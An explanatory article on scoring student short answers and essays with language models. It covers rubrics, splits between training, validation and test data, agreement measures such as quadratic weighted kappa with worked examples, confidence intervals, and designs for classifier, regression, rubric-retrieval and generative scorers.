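# Scoring Short Answers and Essays with Language Models: Reliability, Rubric Levels and the Gap between Validation and Test

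## What it means for a language model to score written answers

Automated scoring uses a computer program to give student writing the score that a human marker would give it. Most current research uses language models, which are neural networks that have learned patterns of wording and meaning from very large amounts of text. Developers either train such a model further on answers that people have already scored (fine-tuning) or instruct it to return a score (prompting).

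Scoring written answers with a language model is attractive because it can save time. Open questions show a student's reasoning more directly than multiple choice does, but they take far longer to mark. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026) observe in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* that schools respond by setting fewer open questions or by returning feedback late.

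### One answer, two markers and a model

*ALICE* (Sun, Gombert and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from its collection of 16,572 German-language answers to science and mathematics questions. Pupils had to use measurements from a solar cell to write two statements of the form "the more ..., the more ..." about how to align the cell. One pupil wrote that the voltage rises as the light source shines more directly on the panel and falls as more of the panel is covered.

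A marker compares this answer with a rubric, the written criteria for each score. A pupil earns 0 for no statement about the angle of the light or the illuminated area, 1 for a statement about either, and 2 for two statements that cover both. A first marker would probably give 2. A second marker, scoring independently, might hesitate because the sample solution names electrical energy where the pupil wrote "voltage", and the rubric leaves open whether that matters. If the second marker gives 1, the testing programme has to settle on one score. Some programmes average the two, some take the higher, and some call in a more experienced third marker when the gap is large. Education Week (1995) described having two markers per text as typical of large essay examinations.

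Better rubrics reduce such disagreement but don't remove it. Sun and colleagues ran pilot rounds and reworded their rubrics after feedback from the markers. Agreement on individual concepts and skills still ranged from 0.65 to 0.86, depending on the subject, on quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. This matters for machine scoring because developers use human scores both to train the model and to evaluate it. Padó and Padó (2021), in *Determinants of grader agreement*, call agreement between graders crucial for building automatic scorers.

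The language model receives the question, the pupil's answer and the possible scores, sometimes with the sample solution and the written criteria, and returns one of the scores. It can replace only the second of two markers, as a program has done since 1999 on the GMAT, an admission test for business schools. It can also replace both markers, or score every answer and pass doubtful ones to a teacher, as in *CHiLLER* (2026).

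### Short answers, essays and separate criteria

The solar-cell question calls for a short answer, which can be anything from a few words to a paragraph. The marker judges it on content, so a clumsy sentence with the right physics earns full marks. Essays are longer, and markers judge them at least partly on organisation, argument and style. In *S-GRADES*, Seuti and Ray Choudhury (2026) describe short-answer and essay scoring as separate research fields with their own datasets, measures and communities, and bring 14 datasets from both onto one platform. The scoring scales in these datasets range from a simple right or wrong to 0–60 points.

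The line between short-answer scoring and essay scoring is less clear than their definitions suggest. Seuti and Ray Choudhury classify a set of English writing tasks done by Chinese high-school students as short answers, though it includes letters and argumentative compositions. Reading-comprehension answers are also hard to classify because they are short but may require literary interpretation.

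A second, independent distinction is between holistic and analytic scoring. A holistic score is a single number for the whole text, while an analytic scheme gives a separate score for each criterion. Sun and colleagues use both. Markers rate how well the pupil answered the question, then rate each scientific concept and each skill, such as reasoning from evidence. The overall score correlates at 0.785 with the concept scores and at 0.631 with the skill scores, so a pupil can miss the question and still show a good grasp of the physics. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) breaks each answer into ten yes-or-no judgments. Some schemes add up the criteria that an answer meets, while in others, like the solar-cell rubric, the marker picks the one level that fits best.

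### Two senses of "rubric"

Sun and colleagues use "rubric" in the teacher's sense, for descriptions in ordinary language of what an answer looks like at each level. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, use the same word for something much thinner. Their formal definition makes the rubric the set of possible grades, {0, 1, ..., G}, where G is the highest grade available. For the solar-cell question that would be {0, 1, 2} and nothing more. The prompt that they use by default contains the question, the answer and a line giving the scale. (One of their sample answers carries 2.5 out of 5, which falls outside the definition; they note that such scales need converting into discrete steps first.)

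A model that receives written criteria can, at least in principle, apply them to a question it has not seen before. A model that receives only the scale has to infer the standard from answers that people have scored, and a new question has none. The abstract of *CHiL(L)Grader* describes a system that "adapts to evolving rubrics". By the paper's definition, this means adapting to new scales and to teachers' corrections, not reading revised criteria.

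An intermediate case is one of the alternative prompts that Raikote and colleagues tried, which describes score bands in words, such as 50 to 74 percent for partial understanding with notable gaps. The bands are the same for every question, so they give a general approach to marking but leave out what a good answer to a particular question must contain. Below, "rubric" means the written criteria, and "scale" or "score levels" means the list of possible scores.

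### From punched cards to language models

Ellis Page, an educational researcher at the University of Connecticut, began Project Essay Grade in December 1964. *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* described the method in 1967. At least four teachers judged each of 272 high-school essays, and clerks typed the essays onto punched cards. A program then measured 30 surface features, including the number of commas, essay length and average word length. Page called these features "proxes", approximations to the qualities that a human judge cares about, which he called "trins". A regression found the weights that best predicted the teachers' scores. When Page derived the weights from 138 essays and applied them to 138 others by different students, the correlations between pairs of judges, four of them human and one the computer, all fell between 0.44 and 0.61,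 and the computer's correlations did not stand out from the rest. Yet the program largely ignored word order, and the possibility that a program could agree with teachers without doing anything like reading has remained a concern in the field.

Page shelved the project, partly because students still wrote in longhand. By the end of the 1990s they were typing, and the Educational Testing Service (ETS), a large American testing organisation, was using its essay engine, e-rater. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a later version built on a small set of features that a person can interpret. For short answers ETS had c-rater, which matched a response against many variants of a model answer. Experts at first wrote those variants by hand for every question, a slow process that Sukkarieh and Stoyanchev (2009) set out to automate. In 2012 the Hewlett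 Foundation paid for public competitions, the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), which gave researchers common data. A review for the Ohio Legislature (2018) summarises the essay study, which tested nine engines on eight tasks, with separate samples for training and evaluation. The short-answer study used 25,683 responses to ten questions from three American states, according to *Contrasting State-of-the-Art in the Machine Scoring of Short-Form Constructed Responses* (2015). The publicity claimed that machines now scored essays as accurately as people. Les Perelman disputed this in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis & Ben Hamner*, noting that half of the "essays" were one-paragraph answers about reading passages.

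BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, removed the need to design features by hand. Developers fine-tuned it on scored answers, and it learned which patterns mattered, but each new question needed its own set of scored answers. Large language models such as GPT-4 seemed to remove that requirement, because a teacher could simply describe the task. However, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (Hardy, 2026) reports that GPT-4-class models working from a prompt alone fell well below the 2012 baselines on the ASAP short answers. The best scorers on that dataset were groups of models, each fine-tuned to a single question and of little use on any other. Newer models have narrowed the gap. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5-mini, prompted with written criteria, came close to fine-tuned models when it scored whole answers to new questions.

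### Training, validation, calibration and test sets

All of these comparisons depend on which answers the developer kept back. Suppose that 200 students sit an exam of five questions and that teachers mark all 1,000 answers. A developer might divide them like this:

| Set | Questions 1 to 4 | Question 5 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 560 answers | none | The model learns from the answers and their scores |
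| Validation | 80 answers | none | The developer compares versions and settings and keeps the best |
| Calibration | 80 answers | none | The developer adjusts the model's confidence, or sets the level below which a person takes over |
| Test, unseen answers | 80 answers | none | Measures the finished scorer on familiar questions |
| Test, unseen questions | none | 200 answers | Measures the finished scorer on a new question |

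When a model scores a new answer to question 2, it has already trained on 140 scored answers to the same question, which probably include the common mistakes and show how teachers scored them. For question 5, it has only the question, whatever criteria the developer supplies, and its general knowledge. Sun and colleagues call this the harder setting.

The test sets are useful only as long as nobody tunes the scorer to them. A developer who tries twenty prompts on the test answers and reports the best result has used the test set as a validation set. Seuti and Ray Choudhury guard against this by withholding the human scores for the test answers, so researchers upload their predictions and get the agreement figures back. The table also doesn't show how the answers were divided. If the developer splits them at random, one student's answer to question 1 may go into training and the same student's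 answer to question 3 into the test. Page put different students in each set, which is stricter and closer to scoring a new class.

Sun and colleagues held out 22 of their 112 questions entirely, then divided the answers to the other 90 between training and a test set of unseen answers. Their validation set is a random tenth of the training data, so every validation answer belongs to a question the model trains on. Raikote and colleagues describe a similar split by time, in which past exams would be used for training, the previous year's for calibration, and the current exam would be scored.

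Raikote and colleagues report 4,031 answers in DAMI, a set from a master's course in data mining, but the 3,770 training answers and 261 test answers already add up to that total. The 260 calibration answers are therefore either missing from the total or also in one of the other sets. If they are in the training set, Raikote and colleagues adjusted the model's confidence on answers it had already learned from, which are a poor guide to how often it is right about new ones. For EngSAF, a set of engineering answers, the training, calibration and test sets add up to the full 5,798 answers.

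### What a wrong score costs

On the solar-cell question, scoring a 2-point answer as a 1 halves the student's mark. Raikote and colleagues stress that assessment determines academic progression, so near a pass mark an error of one point can decide whether a student moves on. An error in the student's favour also does harm, because it hides a misunderstanding from the teacher.

Scoring errors may also affect some students more than others. Hardy gave ChatGPT the same third-grade story twice, changing one word of the prompt so that the writer was "White" in one version and "Black" in the other. ChatGPT gave the first version 1 out of 2 and the second 0, and its comments on the same spelling mistakes were harsher in the second. This single pair of outputs shows that such a difference can occur, but not how often. A teacher who saw only one of the outputs would have had no reason to suspect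 a problem.

Once a scorer is in use, nobody can in practice look up whether a given machine score is right, because a school with human scores for every answer would not need the machine. The school has only a test result from earlier answers, which is useful to the extent that the new answers resemble them. In the invented exam, a school that reuses questions 1 to 4 next year can rely on the unseen-answer figure if next year's students write much as this year's did. A school that sets new questions needs the unseen-question figure, which is weaker evidence than its 200 answers make it look, because they all answer question 5. A scorer that does well on that question may fail on question 6. Even the unseen-question test in *ALICE*, with its 3,096 answers, covers only 22 questions, two of them in physics.

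## How agreement with human markers is measured

The test result that a school relies on is usually a single number for how closely the machine's scores match human ones. There are several ways to compute it, and they can rank the same scorers differently. Suppose that a teacher and a model both score 20 answers on a scale from 0 to 2:

| | Model: 0 | Model: 1 | Model: 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
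| Teacher: 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Teacher: 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Teacher: 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 7 | 20 |

Exact agreement is the share of answers that get the same score from the teacher and the model. Here that is 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 of the 20 answers, or 70 percent. Adjacent agreement also counts answers whose two scores differ by one point. It is 95 percent here, because only one answer has a larger difference, with a 2 from the teacher and a 0 from the model.

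Neither measure allows for luck. If the model had dealt out its six 0s, seven 1s and seven 2s at random, it would still have matched the teacher on about 1.5 of the 0s (5 × 6/20), 2.8 of the 1s and 2.45 of the 2s. That makes 6.75 answers, or 33.75 percent. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the model covers:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.3375) / (1 − 0.3375) = 0.55

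Kappa treats a 0 in place of a 2 as no worse than a 1 in place of a 2. QWK weights each disagreement by the square of its size. *Creating and Evaluating K-12 GenAI Assessment Graders Through Context Engineering* (2026) gives the formula in its usual form:

QWK = 1 − Σ w(i,j) O(i,j) / Σ w(i,j) E(i,j), where w(i,j) = (i − j)² / (N − 1)²

O(i,j) is the share of answers that got i from the human and j from the model, E(i,j) is the share that chance would produce from the same totals, and N is the number of score levels. With three levels, a one-point disagreement has weight 1/4 and a two-point disagreement has weight 1. It is easier to work in counts than in shares, and the result is the same:

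- The observed disagreement is 5 one-point errors × 1/4, plus 1 two-point error × 1, which makes 2.25.
- By chance, the four one-point cells would hold 1.75 + 2.4 + 2.8 + 2.45 = 9.4 answers and the two two-point cells 1.75 + 2.1 = 3.85. The expected disagreement is 9.4 × 1/4 + 3.85 = 6.2.
- QWK = 1 − 2.25/6.2 = 0.64.

The one two-point error supplies almost half of the observed disagreement. If the model had given that answer 1 instead of 0, exact agreement would still be 70 percent and Cohen's kappa would barely change, but QWK would rise to 0.75. (The divisor (N − 1)² appears above and below the line and cancels out. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, prints it as (N + 1)², which does no harm.)

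QWK equals twice the covariance of the two sets of scores, divided by the sum of their variances and the squared difference of their means. For the 20 answers, this gives 2 × 0.395 / (0.59 + 0.6475 + 0.0025), again 0.64. QWK therefore can't exceed the ordinary correlation, and it falls below it when the model's average or spread differs from the teacher's. Most of QWK's odd behaviour comes from the variances in the denominator.

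### Why "within one point" says little on a short scale

On a three-level scale, a program can miss by more than one point only by confusing the bottom score with the top one. A program that gives every answer the middle score, 1, is therefore always within one point, although its QWK is zero. In the table above, assigning the scores at random would have put about 81 percent of answers within one point, which makes the model's 95 percent much less impressive.

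Agreement within one point is more informative on longer scales. If human scores are evenly spread and a program picks scores at random, it lands within one point of the human score 78 percent of the time on a three-level scale, 44 percent on a six-level scale and 6 percent on a 10-to-60 scale. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports this measure alongside QWK because human and machine scores both bunched around their averages and the human assessors were often inconsistent by a point.

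### The same scorer in two classes

Suppose a model scores answers from 0 to 2, gets 80 percent right at every level, and misses the rest by one point. It scores two classes of 100 pupils. In the mixed class, the teacher gave 40 pupils a 0, 20 a 1 and 40 a 2. In the uniform class, the teacher gave 10 pupils a 0, 80 a 1 and 10 a 2. Exact agreement is 80 percent in both classes, and agreement within one point is 100 percent, but quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 0.86 in the mixed class and 0.62 in the uniform one.

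The model's errors are equally frequent and equally large in both classes, but QWK is lower when most pupils get the same score because much less disagreement is expected by chance. This makes some sense, because a scorer that can't tell the few weak answers from the many average ones is of little use. But a reader who sees only the two QWKs would conclude that the model had become worse.

Doewes, Kurdhi and Saxena (2023), in *Evaluating Quadratic Weighted Kappa as the Standard Performance Metric*, constructed an extreme example of the effect. Their two lists of 1,000 scores, almost all of them 9s, have a QWK of only 0.488. They report exact agreement of 99.8 percent, but the printed lists differ in four places, which makes it 99.6 percent.

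They also rearranged a real agreement table from one of the ASAP essay sets, scored 0 to 3. Moving agreed answers onto score 1 lowered QWK from 0.765 to 0.599. Then shifting the largest block of agreed answers from the middle of the scale to its edge raised QWK to 0.855. Exact agreement was 66 percent in all three tables.

### The number of score levels

Brenner and Kliebsch (1996), in *Dependence of Weighted Kappa Coefficients on the Number of Categories*, studied the effect of scale length on ratings in medicine. A small example shows how it works. Suppose that a teacher gives each score from 0 to 5 to ten answers. The model matches 40 of the 60 scores and misses the rest by one point, with two errors upward and two downward at each inner level and two inward at each end. The same 60 pairs of scores can then go into fewer classes:

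| Scale | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six levels, 0 to 5 | 67% | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Three classes (0–1, 2–3, 4–5) | 87% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Two classes (0–2, 3–5) | 93% | 0.87 | 0.87 |

Usually, exact agreement and Cohen's kappa rise as the scale gets shorter, while QWK falls, so a developer could describe a shorter scale as an improvement or a loss depending on the measure. This pattern may not hold in every case, because collapsing a scale also changes the spread of scores. With two classes, all errors are the same size, so kappa and QWK are equal.

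Doewes and colleagues found that a trained model's measured agreement with human markers depends on how the markers' scores are combined. Each ASAP essay has scores from two human markers, which they combined by taking the higher score, the mean or the sum. Summing gives a longer scale. On essay set 1, a ridge regression model had a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.66 against the mean and 0.74 against the sum, which is above the customary threshold of 0.70. A stronger model's QWK rose from 0.71 to 0.78 on the same essays, while its Cohen's kappa fell from 0.53 to 0.35. Part of the rise in QWK may be genuine, since a sum keeps the half points that a rounded mean loses, but the markers' original scores were the same in both cases.

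A QWK on three classes is therefore not comparable to a QWK on six levels, even for the same essays. In *Beyond Holistic Scores*, for instance, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) reduce a six-point scale to three classes (weak, fair and strong) before they train their models. The effects of this step on the models are discussed below.

The same caution applies to reading QWK as a probability. Ormerod and Kwako (2024), in *Automated Text Scoring in the Age of Generative AI for the GPU-poor*, roughly interpret it as the probability, above chance, that two raters agree. In their table, pairs of human markers have a QWK of 0.721 on both essay set 1 and essay set 7, but they gave identical scores to 65 percent of the essays in set 1, where final scores run from 2 to 12, and to only 29 percent in set 7, where they run from 2 to 24.

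### Pooling questions with different maximum marks

An exam often mixes 5-mark and 10-mark questions, and a developer may pool all the answers before computing QWK. Suppose a 5-mark question has 20 answers, four at each mark from 1 to 5, and a 10-mark question has 20 answers, four at each mark from 5 to 9. A program that never reads the answers gives 3 to every answer on the 5-mark question and 7 to every answer on the 10-mark question.

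The program's QWK is 0 on each question alone. When the answers are pooled, the average squared difference between program and teacher is 2, the human scores have a variance of 6, the program's scores have a variance of 4, and the two means are equal. Pooled QWK is 1 − 2/(6 + 4) = 0.80. The pooled value is this high only because the program's scores reflect which question is being marked, and answers to 10-mark questions tend to get higher scores.

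Another program might read the answers, but poorly, with a QWK of 0.40 on each question and the same averages and spread as the teacher. Its pooled QWK would also be 0.80, so pooled QWK doesn't distinguish the two programs.

Putting both questions on a ten-mark scale helps, and the program that never reads then drops to 0.09. Rescaling would help less if one question were much harder than the other, because the program could still raise its agreement by giving low marks on the hard one. It is safer to compute QWK for each question and average the results. Even then, the average can hide differences in what the questions measure. Favero and colleagues do not average trait scores such as "Organization" across essay tasks, because each task's rubric defines the trait differently.

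### Human agreement as a yardstick

Whether a QWK of 0.75 is good depends partly on how well two human markers agree on the same answers. *Using ChatGPT to Score Essays and Short-Form Constructed Responses* (Shermis, 2024) reports that, on the essay sets in the ASAP competitions, pairs of human markers had QWKs between 0.61 and 0.85, and the engines between 0.60 and 0.84. On the short answers, human markers averaged about 0.9 and the competing engines 0.72. An engine with a QWK of 0.75 would have been within the human range on essays but well below the human average on short answers.

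Human-human agreement is not an upper limit, however. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, explains why with classical test theory, the standard statistical model of test scores. Each marker's score is the answer's true score plus a random error, where the true score is the average that a large pool of markers would give. Suppose that true scores have a variance of 3 and each marker's error has a variance of 1. Two markers then correlate at 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. Many datasets, though, compare the machine with the mean of two markers, and averaging halves the error variance. If the averages and spreads match, so that QWK equals the correlation, the same figures give two more reference points:

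- A perfect scorer, which always returns the true score, reaches √(3/3.5) = 0.93 against that mean.
- A scorer with errors as large as one human marker's reaches 3/√(4 × 3.5) = 0.80.

A machine exactly as error-prone as a human marker therefore gets 0.80 where two humans get 0.75, only because the score it is compared with contains less error. A scorer reported to "beat human agreement" by a few hundredths may be no more accurate than a human marker.

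These invented variances are close to the real ones. For the eight ASAP essay sets, Uto estimates an average human-human QWK of 0.754, a human-like level of 0.805 and a ceiling of 0.926. A fine-tuned BERT model averages 0.752. The gaps are much wider on ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by English learners with six separate trait scores, where the same three averages are 0.501, 0.577 and 0.816. BERT scores 0.538 on ELLIPSE, which is above human-human agreement but below what a single human marker would get.

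Uto's calculation assumes that markers' errors are independent. If the markers share a bias, such as a liking for long essays, averaging their scores doesn't remove it, and the true ceiling is lower than the estimate. A model that has learned the same bias will agree well with these markers, and more marking by the same kind of marker won't reveal the problem.

### Comparing the machine with an estimated true score

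Instead of adjusting the yardstick, one can estimate directly how close the machine comes to the true score. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, explore a measure for this that researchers at ETS proposed. The proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) is

PRMSE = 1 − MSE(machine, true score) / variance of the true scores

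where MSE is the average squared difference. Giving everyone the average true score would yield 0, and a perfect scorer would yield 1. Nobody observes true scores, but the error of a human marker adds a known amount to the machine's apparent error, so one can subtract it. In the example above, a machine might have an average squared difference of 1.9 from single human scores. Subtracting the marker's error variance of 1 leaves 0.9, and PRMSE is 1 − 0.9/3 = 0.70.

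The method estimates the error variance from answers that two people have scored, so some answers must be marked twice. Casabianca and colleagues studied an English test for school pupils in which 568 of 11,532 test takers had two human scores. On a task that asked pupils to describe a picture, the two human scores correlated at 0.823. The engine's scores correlated at 0.993 with the estimated true scores, which implies a correlation of about 0.90 with a single human marker. The engine's PRMSE was 0.986, which means that almost all of its apparent error was noise in the human scores.

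PRMSE has no accepted pass mark, and it can conflict sharply with other measures. Casabianca and colleagues mention an item with a PRMSE of 0.25 and a QWK of 0.86. If both figures came from the same scores on the same answers, PRMSE would mathematically have to be above 0.4. They probably come from different samples or from differently processed scores, such as rounded and unrounded ones. PRMSE from a small double-marked sample should be treated as cautiously as any other small-sample estimate.

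### Thresholds for use

Testing organisations need a rule for when a scorer is good enough. The best known comes from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, three researchers at ETS. Casabianca and colleagues, also from ETS, give the criteria as practitioners now apply them:

| Criterion | Threshold |
|---|---|
| QWK or correlation between machine and human scores | at least 0.70 |
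| Loss of QWK compared with human-human agreement | less than 0.10 |
| Standardised difference between the machine's and the humans' mean scores | less than 0.15 |

The QWK threshold is 0.70 because its square is about a half, so a machine that reaches it accounts for roughly half of the variance in human scores. Doewes and colleagues add that the figure is "rounded normally", so a QWK of 0.695 passes. The standardised difference is the difference between the two means divided by the standard deviation of the scores. In the 20-answer table, the means are 1.05 and 1.10 and the human standard deviation is 0.77, so the standardised difference is 0.07. The model passes on that criterion but fails on QWK.

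The criterion that matters depends on the question. Ormerod and Kwako list a human-human QWK of 0.973 for the sixth ASAP short-answer question, so a scorer would need more than 0.87 to meet the limit on loss. On essay set 8, the two human markers reach only 0.624 and would fail the 0.70 rule.

Williamson and colleagues wrote their guidelines for high-stakes tests in which machine scores complement human ones. Meeting them qualifies a program as a second marker but does not show that it can mark alone. Their framework also calls for evidence on how the scores relate to independent measures of ability, whether agreement carries over to other tasks, and how the scores affect particular groups. A machine's average score can be right overall even when its scores are too low for one group and too high for another, so Ormerod computes the standardised difference separately for groups such as English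 learners and pupils with disabilities.

### What to report beside QWK

Doewes and colleagues recommend using several measures and looking at the full agreement table, which shows which scores the machine confuses. They found that kappa with linear weights, which penalizes errors in proportion to their size, was the most stable when they changed how the two human scores were combined. On essay set 1 it was 0.61 for the mean and 0.60 for the sum. It would need its own pass mark, since 0.70 was set for quadratic weights, which use the square of the error. Because kappa compares only two markers at a time, they suggest Fleiss's kappa, Krippendorff's alpha or the average kappa over all pairs for larger groups.

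Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, tested QWK on real and synthetic essay scores while varying dataset size, class imbalance and score range. They recommend variants of Gwet's AC2, a measure for ordered scores that estimates chance agreement differently from QWK. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) describes this estimate as more stable when most items fall in one class.

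AC2 varies less than QWK between the two classes of pupils above. With quadratic weights, the model's AC2 is 0.85 in the mixed class and 0.91 in the uniform one, while its QWK is 0.86 and 0.62. But a program that gives every pupil in the uniform class a 1 without reading the answers gets an AC2 of 0.94, higher than the model's, and a QWK of 0. AC2 is steadier largely because it gives so much credit for matching the most common score, so it is a poor replacement for QWK on its own. Reporting both, along with the result of a program that always gives the most common score, would expose the difference.

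### How precise a QWK is

A QWK from a test set is an estimate, and on a small set it is a loose one. Fisher's z transformation gives a quick interval. Hardy used it to combine 890 published QWKs, because the sampling error of such coefficients shrinks as they approach 1, and the transformed values behave more like a normal distribution:

z = ½ ln((1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK))

For a correlation, z has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of answers, and the same formula serves as an approximation for QWK. With a QWK of 0.70 on 50 answers, z is 0.867 and the standard error is 0.146. Going 1.96 standard errors each way gives 0.581 to 1.153, and converting back gives a 95 percent interval from 0.52 to 0.82. Larger test sets narrow it slowly:

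| Test answers | Interval for a QWK of 0.70 | Interval for a QWK of 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 250 | 0.63 to 0.76 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

With 50 answers, a measured QWK of 0.80 doesn't rule out a true value below 0.70. For the 20 answers at the start of this section, the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.84. The transformation also affects averages over questions. The plain average of 0.60 and 0.90 is 0.75, while averaging on the z scale and converting back gives 0.79, so a paper should state which average it reports.

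The bootstrap makes fewer assumptions than Fisher's z. From a test set of 250 answers, one draws 250 at random with replacement, so that some answers appear more than once and others not at all. One computes QWK on this sample, repeats the process 2,000 times, and drops the 50 lowest and 50 highest results to get the 95 percent interval. This interval reflects the actual distribution of scores, which Fisher's z does not account for. For the uniform class with 250 answers, the kind of large-sample calculation that the bootstrap approximates gives an interval of about 0.52 to 0.71, compared with 0.53 to 0.69 from Fisher's z. With 50 answers the bootstrap is also unreliable, because some samples will contain hardly any answers at the rarer scores.

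To compare two models, one should draw the same answers for both in each resample and look at the interval for the difference in QWK. This interval is usually narrower than one would expect from the models' separate intervals, because both models are scored on the same hard answers.

Both methods treat the answers as independent, but often they aren't. If each student answered five questions, the bootstrap should resample students, keeping each student's answers together. If the aim is to predict performance on new questions, it should resample whole questions, of which the *ALICE* test has only 22.

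## How a language model is made to produce a score

A language model does not return scores by default. It splits text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Developers turn this into a scorer in four main ways:

| Design | Input | Output | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The answer, often with a sample solution | One probability per score level | The probability of the human score |
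| Regression | The same | One number, which a rule cuts into levels | The distance from the human score |
| Rubric-retrieval | The answer, paired with the written description of each level in turn | One match value per level | The probability of the correct description |
| Generative model | A prompt with the question, the answer and the scale | Text that contains the score | The probability of each token in the correct text |

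### A classifier over fixed levels

A language model converts a text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into token probabilities. To build a classifier, developers replace this layer with one that has an output for each score, as *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025) describes. The new layer starts with random weights, so its outputs mean nothing until it has been trained on scored answers.

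For a question scored 0 to 2, the layer returns three numbers, z(0), z(1) and z(2). The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(0)) + exp(z(1)) + exp(z(2))]

The model is trained with the cross-entropy loss, −log p(y), where p(y) is the probability it gives to the human score y. If the teacher gave a 2 and the model puts a probability of 0.7 on 2, the loss is 0.36. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.3 is on 1 or on 0, although QWK penalizes scoring a 2 as 0 much more heavily than scoring it as 1.

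A layer with three outputs can't give every mark on a 5-mark question, and all questions that share the layer must share a set of levels. Sun and colleagues had this problem in *ALICE* when they built classifiers to compare with their main design. Their concept scores have four levels, but some questions lack one of them, so they left that output unused for those questions. Their basic classifier receives the answer and the sample solution, so it mostly learns how close an answer is to a perfect one.

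### One number, cut into levels

In a regression design the final layer has a single output. *IELTS Writing Revision Platform with Automated Essay Scoring and Adaptive Feedback* (2025) trains DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, to estimate an essay's band on the IELTS English test as a continuous number, because the bands have an order. Developers then round such a number to the nearest level or choose cut points on validation answers. (The model keeps only 256 tokens of each essay. The longer IELTS task asks for at least 250 words, which usually take more tokens than that, so the end of the essay may never reach the model.)

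Regression and classification can give the same answer different scores. Suppose markers gave a certain kind of answer a 0 half the time and a 2 the other half. A classifier returns 0 or 2. It matches the marker half the time and is two points off the other half, so its average squared error is 2. A regression model trained on squared error returns 1, which never matches the marker but has an average squared error of 1. Regression therefore tends to favour QWK over exact agreement.

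Ordinal models fall between the two. They compute one number s for the answer and learn cut points c(j) during training. The probability of a score above level j is σ(s − c(j)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. With cut points at 0 and 2 and s = 1.5, the probability of a score above 0 is 0.82 and of a score above 1 is 0.38. The probabilities of scores 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 0.18, 0.44 and 0.38.

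*Beyond Response Scoring* (2026) uses one model with regression, ordinal and classification outputs to score mathematics answers. All three outputs are used in training, but the final score comes from the ordinal output. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) tested every combination of six language models and four kinds of output layer on 600 essays, and ordinal logistic regression did best. The study trained only the output layers, so the ranking might change when the whole model is trained.

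### Matching the answer to each level's description

Sun and colleagues' main design, rubric-retrieval, makes the written criteria part of the input. On the solar-cell question, one pupil wrote only that the more the angle differs, the more the measured values differ. The program turns this answer into three inputs, each with the description of one level and, optionally, the question and the sample solution. For each input the model returns one number for how well the answer fits the description, and a softmax compares the three. With invented match values, the result might be:

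| Level | Description | Match value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No statement about the angle or the illuminated area | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| 1 | A statement about one of them | 1.9 | 0.63 |
| 2 | Two statements that cover both | 0.9 | 0.23 |

The correct level is 1, so the loss is −log 0.63 = 0.46. Training raises the match value of the correct description relative to the others.

A simpler design would check separately whether the answer fits each description. This works badly when descriptions overlap, as they usually do in *ALICE*, because an answer that makes two required statements also fits the description for making one. The softmax makes the probabilities of the levels sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. It covers only the levels of the current question, so one model can score questions with two, three or four levels, and a new question needs only its own descriptions.

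This design is slower than a classifier because the model processes each answer once per level. Encoding answers and descriptions separately would save time, because the program could store the encoded descriptions and reuse them. In Sun and colleagues' tests, that variant did about as well on familiar questions but generally worse on new ones, where rubric-retrieval had its clearest advantage over classifiers.

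### A model that writes the score

In *CHiL(L)Grader*, Raikote and colleagues keep the model's ability to generate text. Their default prompt contains the question, the student's answer and the maximum mark, but no criteria or reference answer. The model should reply with a short string such as `{"grade": 8, "max_grade": 10}`. During training, it receives scored answers in this format and learns to give the correct string a high probability.

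A program could let the model write its reply and read off the mark. Raikote and colleagues instead compute a probability for every possible mark:

1. The program writes out the complete reply for each mark from 0 to the maximum.
2. For each token in a reply, it takes the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the tokens before it.
3. It adds up these logarithms to get a value z(g) for each mark g.
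4. A softmax over all the z(g) gives the probabilities, and the mark with the highest one becomes the score.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities gives the logarithm of their product, so z(g) is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly that reply. The softmax divides each reply's probability by the total probability of all legal replies.

A scorer needs the probability of the whole reply because a mark of 10 can take more than one token. Qwen-2.5-7B, the model that Raikote and colleagues use, splits numbers into digits, so "10" is two tokens. Suppose that on a 10-mark question the model's probabilities for the first digit are 0.40 for 8, 0.20 for 9, 0.10 for 7 and 0.30 for 1. After a 1, the probabilities are 0.9 for a 0 and 0.1 for the comma that ends the number. A mark of 10 then has a probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, and a mark of 1 has a probability of 0.30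 × 0.1 = 0.03. A program that used only the first digit would give a mark of 1 a probability of 0.30. The scorer returns 8 with a confidence of 0.40.

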